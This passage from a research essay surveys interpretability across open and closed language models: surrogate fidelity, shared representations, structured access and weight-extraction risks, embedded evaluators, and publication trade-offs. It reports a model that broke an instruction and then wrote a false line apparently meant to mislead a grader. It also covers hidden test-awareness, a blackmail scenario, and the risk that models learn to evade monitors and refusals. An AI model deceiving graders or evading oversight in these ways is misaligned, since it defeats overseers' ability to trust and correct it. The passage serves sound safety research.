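Random variation explains very little of the disagreement on attributions. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and found that perfect agreement would have scored at least 0.91 even for the noisiest pair. Some of the agreement does not depend on the sentences' content. Deleting the question lowers almost any model's confidence in its answer, and effects like this could account for about 0.18 of the 0.45. For sentences from the passage alone, the median was 0.40, and such effects accounted for almost none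 of it.

An earlier ICML abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. The full paper also breaks the results down by the correct answer, which weakens that conclusion.

| Prompts | Agreement on answers | Agreement on attributions | Pairs that agree more on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
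| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Good models have positive log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". This alone makes their log-odds highly correlated over all prompts. Among prompts with the same correct answer, the correlation depends much more on whether the models are confident about the same questions, and they agree much less about that. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so the effect of the correct answer largely cancels out.

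The last two rows don't prove that models agree better on reasons than on answers, because keeping only the prompts that both models get right narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself lowers a correlation. It seems safest to say that these models usually agree on the answer, agree moderately on which sentences matter, and agree little on how confident to be. Agreement on answers is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because the pairs that agreed most on answers nearly always agreed most on attributions too.

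These results are weak evidence about the strongest closed models. Of the six models the team reached through an interface, three are closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) and three are Llama models with public weights. The team left out Claude and the GPT-5 models because they return no token probabilities. Closed models can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but these differed from the results the team had collected about two months earlier. A surrogate checked against a closed model may therefore need checking again later.

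### When a surrogate names the right sentence

How well Qwen2.5 14B explains GPT-4o varies widely between prompts, which a median does not show. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the most important sentence for Qwen was also the most important for GPT-4o in 82% of cases. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's in 63% of cases, and a random choice would have matched in 29%. On the other prompts, Qwen's sentence matched in only 47% of cases.

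A researcher can therefore tell from the surrogate alone where its explanations are more likely to hold. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict this. The method also worked much better for the answer "true" than for "false", probably because a passage often states a true fact in one sentence but may not mention a false one.

Surrogates did worst on the target's mistakes. When one of the six targets gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, their most important sentences matched in 40% to 49% of cases, even in the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, they matched in 66% to 80%. This seriously limits the use of surrogates in safety research, which often tries to explain failures that a weaker or differently trained model may not share.

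### The access-validity inversion

For the five models they ran themselves, Chlenski and colleagues could also compare internal signals. They measured how much attention each model paid to a sentence and how far the final activation moved when they deleted it. If $\Delta z$ is this movement and $v = u_{\text{true}} - u_{\text{false}}$, the attribution is

$$\Delta\ell = \lVert \Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\cos(\Delta z, v).$$

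A deletion can move the activation a long way without affecting the answer if the movement is at right angles to $v$. Across models, attention (median $r^2$ of 0.90) and the size of the movement (0.84) correlated closely, but the movement's direction relative to $v$ correlated much less (0.20). Attention in one model predicted almost none of the variation in another model's attributions (0.002).

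The team calls this the *access-validity inversion*. Examining attention patterns requires access to a model's internals, but the patterns look very similar across models and reveal little about what the answer depends on. Two models with nearly identical patterns may still give answers that depend on different things. Deleting sentences tests this dependence directly and requires only an interface to the model.

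The contrast is partly a result of how the comparison was set up. Attention is never negative, but an attribution can be. When the team ignored the sign, attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. For sentences from the passage, the size of the change in activation explained 43%. Deletion also has an advantage because the team defined attributions by deletion. The team didn't test activation patching, sparse autoencoders or circuits. The study is good evidence against treating similar attention patterns as a sign of similar reasons, but it doesn't show that internal methods in general transfer badly.

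### Why another study reports over 90% fidelity

More encouragingly, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that explanations from small open models reach over 90% of the fidelity of explanations from the expensive model being explained. They wanted to save money, because explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 inputs can take 50,000 queries and cost over $100.

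Liu and colleagues used two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which alter an input in many ways, record the model's answers and fit a simple formula showing how much each part of the input contributed. They then measured how often the formula predicts the target model's answers on altered inputs. When the task was to classify sentences as positive or negative, a LIME explanation from Qwen2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers 89.6% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-4o's own explanation. On exam questions, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%. The "over 90%" is the ratio of the first figure to the second in such pairs.

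This measure is more lenient than a correlation between attributions. In the bridge example, suppose the effects of deleting sentences add up. Even with both sentences about cycling deleted, each model still has log-odds of 0.3, so both answer "true" no matter which sentences are deleted. An explanation of model A would then predict all of model B's answers, even though the two models rely on different sentences.

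Liu and colleagues also screen out cases where a small model is likely to fail. They first test it on up to 50 inputs from a task and use it only if its explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own. Even then, they use it only on inputs where both models give the same answer, and pay to query the target for the rest. A ratio above 90% therefore partly reflects this screening.

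The explanations were still useful in practice. When Liu and colleagues put misleading examples into GPT-4o's prompts, its accuracy on the sentence task fell below 80%. Removing the examples that a small Qwen model's explanations identified as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% when removing examples at random.

The two studies can both be right. Predicting the target's answers in cases where the models agree may be enough for shortening or cleaning up a prompt, but explaining why the target gave an answer requires the attributions to match too. Neither study shows whether the models compute their answers in the same way.

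### How much internal structure models share

Researchers outside the companies that develop closed models can compare internals only between open models. If the internals of open models from different developers have a lot in common, a closed model probably shares some of it.

They shouldn't expect identical internals. Suppose one step of a model multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

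$$W h = (W A^{-1})(A h).$$

Two models can produce exactly the same outputs from different activations. If one applies weights $W$ to an activation $h$, the other can apply $WA^{-1}$ to $Ah$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. Building on this point, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared how ten models order pairs of texts from most to least similar. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for next-token probabilities and 0.62 for middle-layer activations. But a simple classifier for eight categories of meaning, trained on one model, was 66% accurate on others, compared with 72% on the same model and 12.5% by chance.

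The best-known claim in this area is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common similarity scores rise just because networks are deeper or wider. After correcting for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

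Other comparisons suggest that the shared structure is useful. Hu and colleagues used the way context moves words in Qwen2.5 7B to predict how it would move other words in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Their predictions were consistently better than those from shuffled data. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four small models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 80.3% of the variance in their activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs, and the same feature descriptions worked across the models. Their training rewards features that work in all four models, so they conclude only that a shared dictionary is possible. When they trained SAEs separately and matched the features afterwards, the features corresponded much less closely.

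*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a shared SAE for four model families that also worked on OLMo without retraining. But the texts that most strongly activated a feature in different models typically overlapped by only 57%. Connecting a new model to either kind of shared dictionary also requires its activations, which outsiders can't get from Claude or GPT.

The similarity may not extend to reasoning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared open models from eight families on 800 problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models process input in similar ways but reason differently.

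Neither number is conclusive. In another of their comparisons, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612, so a high score needn't reflect anything the models have learned. Two models can also score low because they hold the same information in different coordinates, as in Picozzi's argument. Rotations don't affect the measure, but some other changes of coordinates do. The results are a good reason not to assume that a reasoning circuit found in one model exists in another, but they don't show that it's absent.

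Interventions provide stronger evidence. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a joint dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, translated it through the dictionary and added it to Qwen's activations. Qwen then flattered the user in a very similar way. They had found the direction in Llama without using the dictionary, so the method did not guarantee this result.

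### Features that belong to one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken were mainly looking for differences between models, so they reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model could use. In Qwen they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics. In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, between gpt-oss-20b and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

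Reserving features for one model can also make shared features look exclusive to it. In tests with artificial data, this method produced more such false positives than an ordinary joint dictionary. But the three features match known differences in how the models behave, and steering with them had the expected effects. The features probably reflect the developers' choices of training data and post-training. Someone who had studied only Llama would have had no reason to look for the censorship feature in Qwen.

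Model size also matters. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers agreed poorly with those of every other model, including larger Qwen models, although its attention patterns were similar to theirs. The team also found that only instruction-tuned models gave clearly different log-odds for true and false statements, so the access-validity inversion may depend on post-training. The introspection results also suggest that post-training matters, since versions of Claude without it failed that test.

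Some findings about post-trained models do not depend on post-training. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solves block-stacking puzzles in which the actions have misleading names. As the model reasons, its activations for each action become more like those for the same action under other names. The researchers found the same change in reasoning models based on Qwen and Llama and in ByteDance's Seed-OSS. The change also occurred in the base version of Seed-OSS, only slightly more slowly.

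### Which claims transfer best

Methods transfer best from open models to closed ones because probes, activation patching and the J-lens rely on parts that nearly all transformers have, such as the residual stream. A company can check whether a method works on its own model, but the method may need different settings or be less accurate there, so success rates measured on open models may not hold.

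General mechanisms are less certain, but researchers can have some confidence in those found in several unrelated model families and at several sizes. Induction heads meet this standard, and the change that QwQ-32B undergoes during reasoning is a promising candidate. A mechanism found in only one Qwen model is just a hypothesis about Claude. Outsiders can sometimes test its predictions. If the mechanism implies that deleting a certain sentence should reverse Claude's answer, they can delete the sentence and see whether the answer reverses. A correct prediction supports the hypothesis, although a different mechanism could have the same effect.

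Findings transfer worst when they concern details of a particular model, such as the layer where a circuit sits, the meaning of an individual feature, or a habit from post-training. Choosing a surrogate from the same family helps only a little, at least on BoolQ, where median agreement on attributions was 0.49 for models in the same family and 0.44 for models in different families. If a closed model deceives users in a situation where Qwen is honest, a researcher can learn from Qwen which methods to try, but not why the closed model deceives.

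## Access to closed models without published weights

To find out why a closed model deceives its users, somebody has to experiment on that model. A company can let outside researchers do this without releasing the weights, either by running their experiments on its own servers or by bringing some of them into the company. As of the end of 2026, companies are starting to bring researchers in, but no large developer seems to offer outsiders an interface to a closed model's activations.

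### Running an experiment on a company's servers

Suppose researchers want to know which attention heads in a closed model supply "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". They send the company that prompt, a second prompt with a cellist's name, the label of one head, and a score to measure, such as the logit of "trumpet" minus the logit of "cello". The company's server checks that the request uses only permitted operations, then patches the head's output from the second prompt into the run on the first. It returns only the change in the score, so the researchers never see the weights or activations.

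NDIF already runs experiments remotely on open models, but it returns whatever internal values the researcher asks for. A company protecting its weights would have to restrict what it returns. Bucknall and Trager (2023) point out in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that some experiments can still be run without showing anyone these values. The server can train a probe and report only its accuracy, or set a component to zero and show how the output changes.

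The company has to limit what it returns because activations can give the weights away. Suppose one step of the model multiplies a vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, and an outsider can see both $x$ and the result $y$. If $x$ has $d$ entries, the outsider collects $d$ independent examples, puts the inputs side by side in a matrix $X$ and the results in $Y$, and solves

$$Y = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = YX^{-1}.$$

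Bucknall and Trager warn that anyone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximately infer its weights without much difficulty. Rounding errors aside, a text of slightly more than 10,000 tokens could be enough for a model of width 10,000.

Returning one number per experiment makes this kind of theft very slow. A matrix that turns 10,000 numbers into 40,000 has 400 million entries. If an outsider needs about one returned number per entry and the company allows 1,000 experiments a day, copying that one matrix would take over a thousand years.

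The architecture is harder to hide. To choose which head to patch, researchers must know how many heads and layers the model has. Even complete sets of token logits reveal the model's width, $d$, a leak that Charnock and colleagues warn about. A model may produce 100,000 logits at each position, but it computes them all from a final vector of $d$ numbers, so at most $d$ of these sets can be linearly independent.

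Another risk is misuse, since someone who can change activations might suppress whatever makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company can monitor an interface, limit the number of requests and block a user at any time. It would lose these controls if it published the weights. Competitors might also train their own models on what the interface returns. They can already do this with the text from an ordinary paid interface, so a few patching scores would add little to the risk, though full activations might add a lot.

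The amount of computation and data required depends heavily on the method. Patching takes a few runs of the model per experiment. Training a sparse autoencoder can take 100 tebibytes of activations or more, as it did for Gemma Scope. No company would send out that much data, so the training would have to use the company's own machines.

A much cheaper service could return the ten words that the Jacobian lens ranks highest at a chosen layer. Anthropic has already fitted lenses for several Claude models, so outsiders could see results for their own prompts instead of only the ones Anthropic published.

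Some technical safeguards would allow more access to closed models. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from the non-profit OpenMined in which researchers write their code using a mock version of the system, and the company that owns the real system then runs the code on it. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor, could keep the weights hidden from the researchers and the researchers' code hidden from the company. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools to need further work before they can handle large computations reliably.

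### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers to find out how much access safety researchers need. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 studied a model that the researchers or their organization had built, 9 studied open models and 2 combined several kinds of access. None relied on a company's interface alone, which isn't surprising because the interfaces of the time exposed no activations. The sample overstates the share of papers by insiders, because the search started from papers by five AI companies and laboratories.

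Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that their access to models largely determined which projects they took on. One described a task in which the model has to remember that $x$ and $y$ stand for certain words. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled. The researcher doubted that it made sense to look for the mechanism in a model that could hardly do the task.

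One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever provide that much access. One thought researchers could trace which components matter without seeing the model's internal numbers, while another objected that even this would reveal much of the architecture.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a "research API", an interface with more functions than the commercial one. It would offer token logits, stable versions, fine-tuning, groups of related models and more information about each model. They left out reading and changing activations because this access was highly sensitive and the methods that used it were immature. One interviewee said no interpretability technique was yet practical on the largest models.

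The second reason is now much weaker. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to check Opus 4.6 before release, and outsiders have fitted a Jacobian lens to an open model with 397 billion parameters. The sensitivity remains, but an interface that returns only scores would reduce it considerably.

### Which scientific claims a closed model can support

Access to activations alone would not make a closed model a good object of study. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) identify three problems with drawing conclusions from closed models, which they define as systems that take in text and return text.

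The *versioning problem* is that a company can change a model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognizing prime numbers, in which scores changed by as much as 60% from the March 2023 versions to the June ones. Companies also retire old models.

A company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model in its chat product. This creates the *credit assignment problem*. If the product does a sum correctly, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the calculator did it.

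The *information restriction problem* is that a product may not show information researchers need, such as the probabilities a model assigns to words. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of someone who forgot a pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the situation, researchers can compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water", even if the model is unlikely to write either word, but they can't do this with text output alone. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, because it also depends on how well the model answers questions.

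| Problem | What a company could do without publishing weights | What published weights provide |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced updates | Let users choose an exact version and keep it available | A fixed copy |
| Hidden components | Offer the bare model without added instructions, filters or tools | The model on its own |
| Missing information | Return probabilities and activations, and run interventions | All of these, but not the training data or checkpoints |

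An interface for interventions would therefore solve only part of the third problem. If the company changed the model every month, researchers could find a circuit in March and have no way to check it in June. They would also have to trust that the server was running the right version. Repeating a fixed set of prompts would reveal some changes, as it did when Chlenski and colleagues noticed a shift in Gemini's results, but identical answers don't prove that the internals are the same.

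Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models that return only text can't support research on internal mechanisms, and that open weights are sometimes not enough either, because some questions require the training data. They accept closed models for some purposes. One good result from a closed model shows that a system can do a task, even if nobody can repeat the result. Using a closed model to produce a mathematical proof is also acceptable, because people can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. Researchers who study how AI affects people should generally study the products people use.

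They also advise against choosing a closed model merely because its reported performance is better. This advice is sensible for most science but harder to follow in safety research, where an open model may not have the failure being studied. In that case, it is better to get the company to fix the problems in the table.

### Bringing outsiders into the company

Regulators have so far put little pressure on companies to do this. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code's three standards as three levels of access: "best practice" means black-box access, "the state of the art" adds some view of the internals, and only "more innovative" processes include gradients and changes to the model. Under this interpretation, a company could follow best practice without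 giving evaluators access to any activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In autumn 2026, companies began to admit evaluators to their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

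The terms of access vary. A Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026) describes some of the terms of METR's agreement with Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms of OpenAI's pilots.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Limits on publication |
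|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but Anthropic can redact set categories, including model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers' control | OpenAI can request redactions, and statements by employees need its confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
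| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Evaluators inside a company can study more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught recent incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Access to training checkpoints and data could be as valuable for interpretability as access to activations. For example, Anthropic needed the training data to explain why Opus 4.6 switched languages.

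Goodfire's is the only one of these pilots built mainly around interpretability, and its independence is the easiest to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for checking OpenAI's claims.

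Fellowships have done more for outside researchers. Two Anthropic fellows wrote circuit-tracer, and another invented natural language autoencoders. People who never joined the programme now use their code, but findings about Claude's internals don't spread in the same way.

Companies can also invite reviews, as Anthropic did with its workspace paper. Neel Nanda received a draft but no access to Claude, so his team had to run its tests on Qwen. METR has had much deeper access for some of its reviews. Invited reviewers can evidently disagree with the company in public, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

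### Who chooses, and who can check

The company still decides much in all these arrangements. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides on any request for further access. Transluce writes that the pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot too, perhaps so much that Apollo won't be able to reach a definite finding.

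Evaluators can at least disclose such limits. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, and disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check METR's account of what the redacted evidence showed.

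Redactions of this kind would especially damage an interpretability study, because describing a circuit means identifying particular components in particular layers, and Anthropic may redact information about model architecture. An evaluator might be able to publish that a model recognizes when it is being tested, but not where in the network this happens or how to look for it.

A second team could repeat such a study if the company kept the exact model version, the prompts and the analysis code. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes *clean rooms*, isolated environments for analyzing sensitive information with less risk of exposing it. A company could let a team it didn't choose rerun the analysis in a clean room. It could also open a narrow interface to the same model version, so that many more researchers could test the published claim with their own prompts. None of the arrangements in the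 table above includes either step.

In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's fully open post-training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples. Anyone can download the same materials and check the result. But if Goodfire traces a fault in one of OpenAI's models to its training data, outsiders will see only the evidence that OpenAI lets Goodfire publish.

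## What would be lost if labs kept their results

Companies choose whether to publish their interpretability research. If they stopped publishing it, outsiders would still have open models and most of the shared software, and they would probably invent many of the same methods. But they would lose most of the evidence about which methods work on the strongest models, and nearly all of what they know about what happens inside those models.

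### Methods that outsiders also found

The history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggests that outsiders don't always need a company to show them a method. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, who worked outside the large AI companies, reported that SAEs had found understandable features in small Pythia models. About three weeks later, Anthropic reported similar results on its own one-layer model. Both groups had earlier work to build on. SAEs draw on decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out, and in 2022 Anthropic had published an influential study of how networks fit many concepts into few neurons. Still, outsiders would have had the method even if Anthropic had kept its 2023 paper private.

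Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) translate an activation into text and back. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, the Consistency Lens, in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit it in their May 2026 paper on NLAs, and Roger advised them early in the project. EleutherAI worked on a related idea, using a language model to predict how active each SAE feature would be from a written description of it.

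The closest match came from Chalnev, whose work Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned about while they were preparing their paper. Chalnev also trained one model to describe activations and another to rebuild them, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. The most visible difference is in the reward. Chalnev used the cosine similarity between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{h}$, while the Anthropic team used the squared error. For vectors of length 1, these are nearly the same thing:

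$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{h}\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot\hat{h} = 2 - 2\cos(h,\hat{h}).$$

The Anthropic team scales activations to length 1. If the rebuilt vectors also have length 1, both rewards rank any set of descriptions in the same order.

Chalnev's results were much less encouraging than Anthropic's. On Qwen3 8B, the rebuilt activation was closest to the correct original among 1,000 candidates in 95.7% of cases, so the descriptions carried a lot of information. But on each of six yes-or-no questions about a text, a simple probe on the activation did better than a language model that read the description. On the question about the text's language, the probe was right 99.5% of the time and the language model 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Chalnev suspected this was because the training text was all in English, and training on several languages raised the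 model's score to 78.5%. The descriptions still seemed to be mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

Anthropic applied its version of the method to much larger models and used it to trace Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. Someone who had seen only Chalnev's early results, where the first version couldn't even identify a language, would have had little reason to spend hundreds of GPU-hours on a bigger one. Outsiders could think of the method without Anthropic, but they needed a company to show that it was worth the compute. Similarly, small groups could try SAEs on small models in 2023, but the first strong evidence that SAEs work on a large commercial model came from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

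These cases may make outsiders look more self-sufficient than they are. Chalnev started from the design and training data of activation oracles, an earlier method whose inventors included Anthropic researchers. If companies had published nothing, Chalnev might have had to start with much less. A method that one company found and kept secret also wouldn't show up in a history like this one, because people notice a parallel invention only when both inventors publish.

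### What companies take from outsiders

Companies also build on ideas from outside. Anthropic's Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The NLA paper draws on LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2024. They train a model to answer questions about another model's activations, using conversations for which they already know the answers. For example, they save activations from a conversation where a user asks for a paradox about quantum mechanics, then train the model to say what the assistant is doing.

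*Activation Oracles*, by Marks, Karvonen and colleagues, trained such models on more varied tasks and found that they could answer questions far removed from their training. In one test, an oracle examined a model that hints at a secret word but never says it, and revealed the word. Anthropic published this work on its alignment research site, but it's hard to say whether the method came from inside or outside the company. Three of its inventors, Marks, Kantamneni and Ong, also worked on the NLA paper, but another, Dumas, wrote the nnterp library.

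Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used Pan and colleagues' data on Opus 4.6 to test whether a model that has learned to describe activations also learns more easily to answer questions about them. Such a model did better than one without that preparation. But a simpler exercise from the activation oracle work, which needs less compute, was often just as good. In that exercise, the model reproduces up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation. The team concluded that NLA training isn't currently the most practical way to get a strong activation oracle. Anthropic took both the dataset and the exercise that often matched its own method from earlier work.

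Outsiders also find faults in what researchers release. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests the public oracles for Qwen3 on tasks unlike those in their training. The oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and when asked for more detail, they confidently made it up. Some apparent successes came from guessing the text near the activation and paraphrasing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble with their oracles for Opus 4.6. Rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%, and one oracle answered a question about electronic locks with an irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

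Anthropic starts NLA training from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. In a test on NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. The NLA still rebuilt activations almost as accurately, but 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. It was somewhat robust to milder changes in the guesses. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that a description is true. This matters to Anthropic at least as much as to anyone else, because it uses NLAs to audit its models.

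Smaller contributions come from ordinary discussion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased and shuffled NLA descriptions after training to check for hidden codes. A reader raised the idea of making such changes during training to prevent the codes, and Kantamneni replied that this seemed reasonable to explore.

A company could keep many of these benefits for a while by reading outsiders' papers and publishing nothing itself. It would first lose outside tests of its methods, because outsiders can test only the methods they know about. The supply of new ideas would probably shrink more slowly, as outsiders had fewer recent methods to build on. Nobody seems to have measured how much a company's interpretability research depends on outside work. Citations show which ideas a company used, but not how long its own staff would have taken to find them.

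### Findings that only a company could make

Outsiders could not have made some of the observations in the NLA paper. In one training task, the instructions told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the NLA descriptions of its activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic found this case in a training transcript during its audit before release. Outsiders with access to the finished model would have had neither the transcript nor the activations.

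In 10 of 16 safety and capability tests of Opus 4.6, the NLA's descriptions showed signs in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Another example comes from a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. In the transcript the paper shows, Opus 4.6 declined without voicing any suspicion, but the NLA described the situation as feeling constructed to manipulate the model.

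The NLA also missed many cases. Across all the blackmail transcripts, suspicion of a test appeared more often in Opus 4.6's responses than in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers read only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, which explains some of the misses. But the descriptions did not reflect the suspicion even right next to a sentence that openly mentioned a test. Readers can account for these misses because the paper reports them.

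Readers can use these findings even though they can't repeat the experiments. Another developer whose model switches languages can search its own data for translated prompts with untranslated answers. People who design safety tests can stop treating a model's silence as a sign that it hasn't recognized the test. Outside researchers can look for the same behaviour in open models. Michaelov and colleagues accept that even a closed model can show that something is possible, and Anthropic's findings do at least that if its account is accurate.

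Publication can also reveal that a result is fragile. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received a formula that rewards even numbers, and a user then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the change into a steering vector and applied it. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, which suggests that the descriptions captured something the model was using.

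Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the model's behaviour in this experiment depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to occur through the public interface. Without this disclosure, an outsider who tried the prompt there would probably have concluded that the claim was false. Outsiders still can't check the steering, which is the more important part of the experiment, but because of the disclosure they can give the result less weight than the finding about Russian, which the faulty training data supports.

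### Reasons to keep results private

The most serious reason to withhold results is that knowledge about safeguards helps people get around them. A detailed account of how a model recognizes dangerous requests could help someone avoid triggering its refusals, and a list of the features a monitoring system tracks could help them evade that system. Barez and colleagues warn of both risks and advise researchers to weigh the harm and sometimes not to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an unsolved question how to communicate results with the least risk of misuse. If a company needs months to replace a safeguard in a widely used product, attackers may benefit from a publication long before defenders do.

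Future models could learn from these papers too, since developers train models on text from the internet. A paper on detecting deception may become training data for the models whose deception it is supposed to help detect. Barez and colleagues write that sufficiently capable models may learn to resist analysis, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. They foresee a possible arms race between models and interpretability methods, with no clear end. Where the danger is uncertain and potentially severe, there is a strong argument for waiting, because a company can still publish later but can't take back a paper it has published.

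Companies also have commercial reasons to keep results private, and these overlap with a concern about safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, finds that interpretability had historically done little to make models more capable, but lists recent exceptions, including new architectures inspired by induction heads and efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens. A company that publishes such an insight pays for the research and shares the benefit with its competitors. If some of those competitors are less careful about safety, publishing may leave everyone worse off.

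Publishing also takes time that researchers could devote to examining the next model. Neuronpedia's team, for example, took two months to prepare its open release. No comparable figure seems to exist for a company's interpretability team. Barez and colleagues raise a related concern that interpretability research as a whole can draw money and effort away from safeguards that would reduce risk sooner. By the same reasoning, a company with few interpretability researchers might make its models safer by having them fix faults instead of writing papers.

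### How far these reasons go

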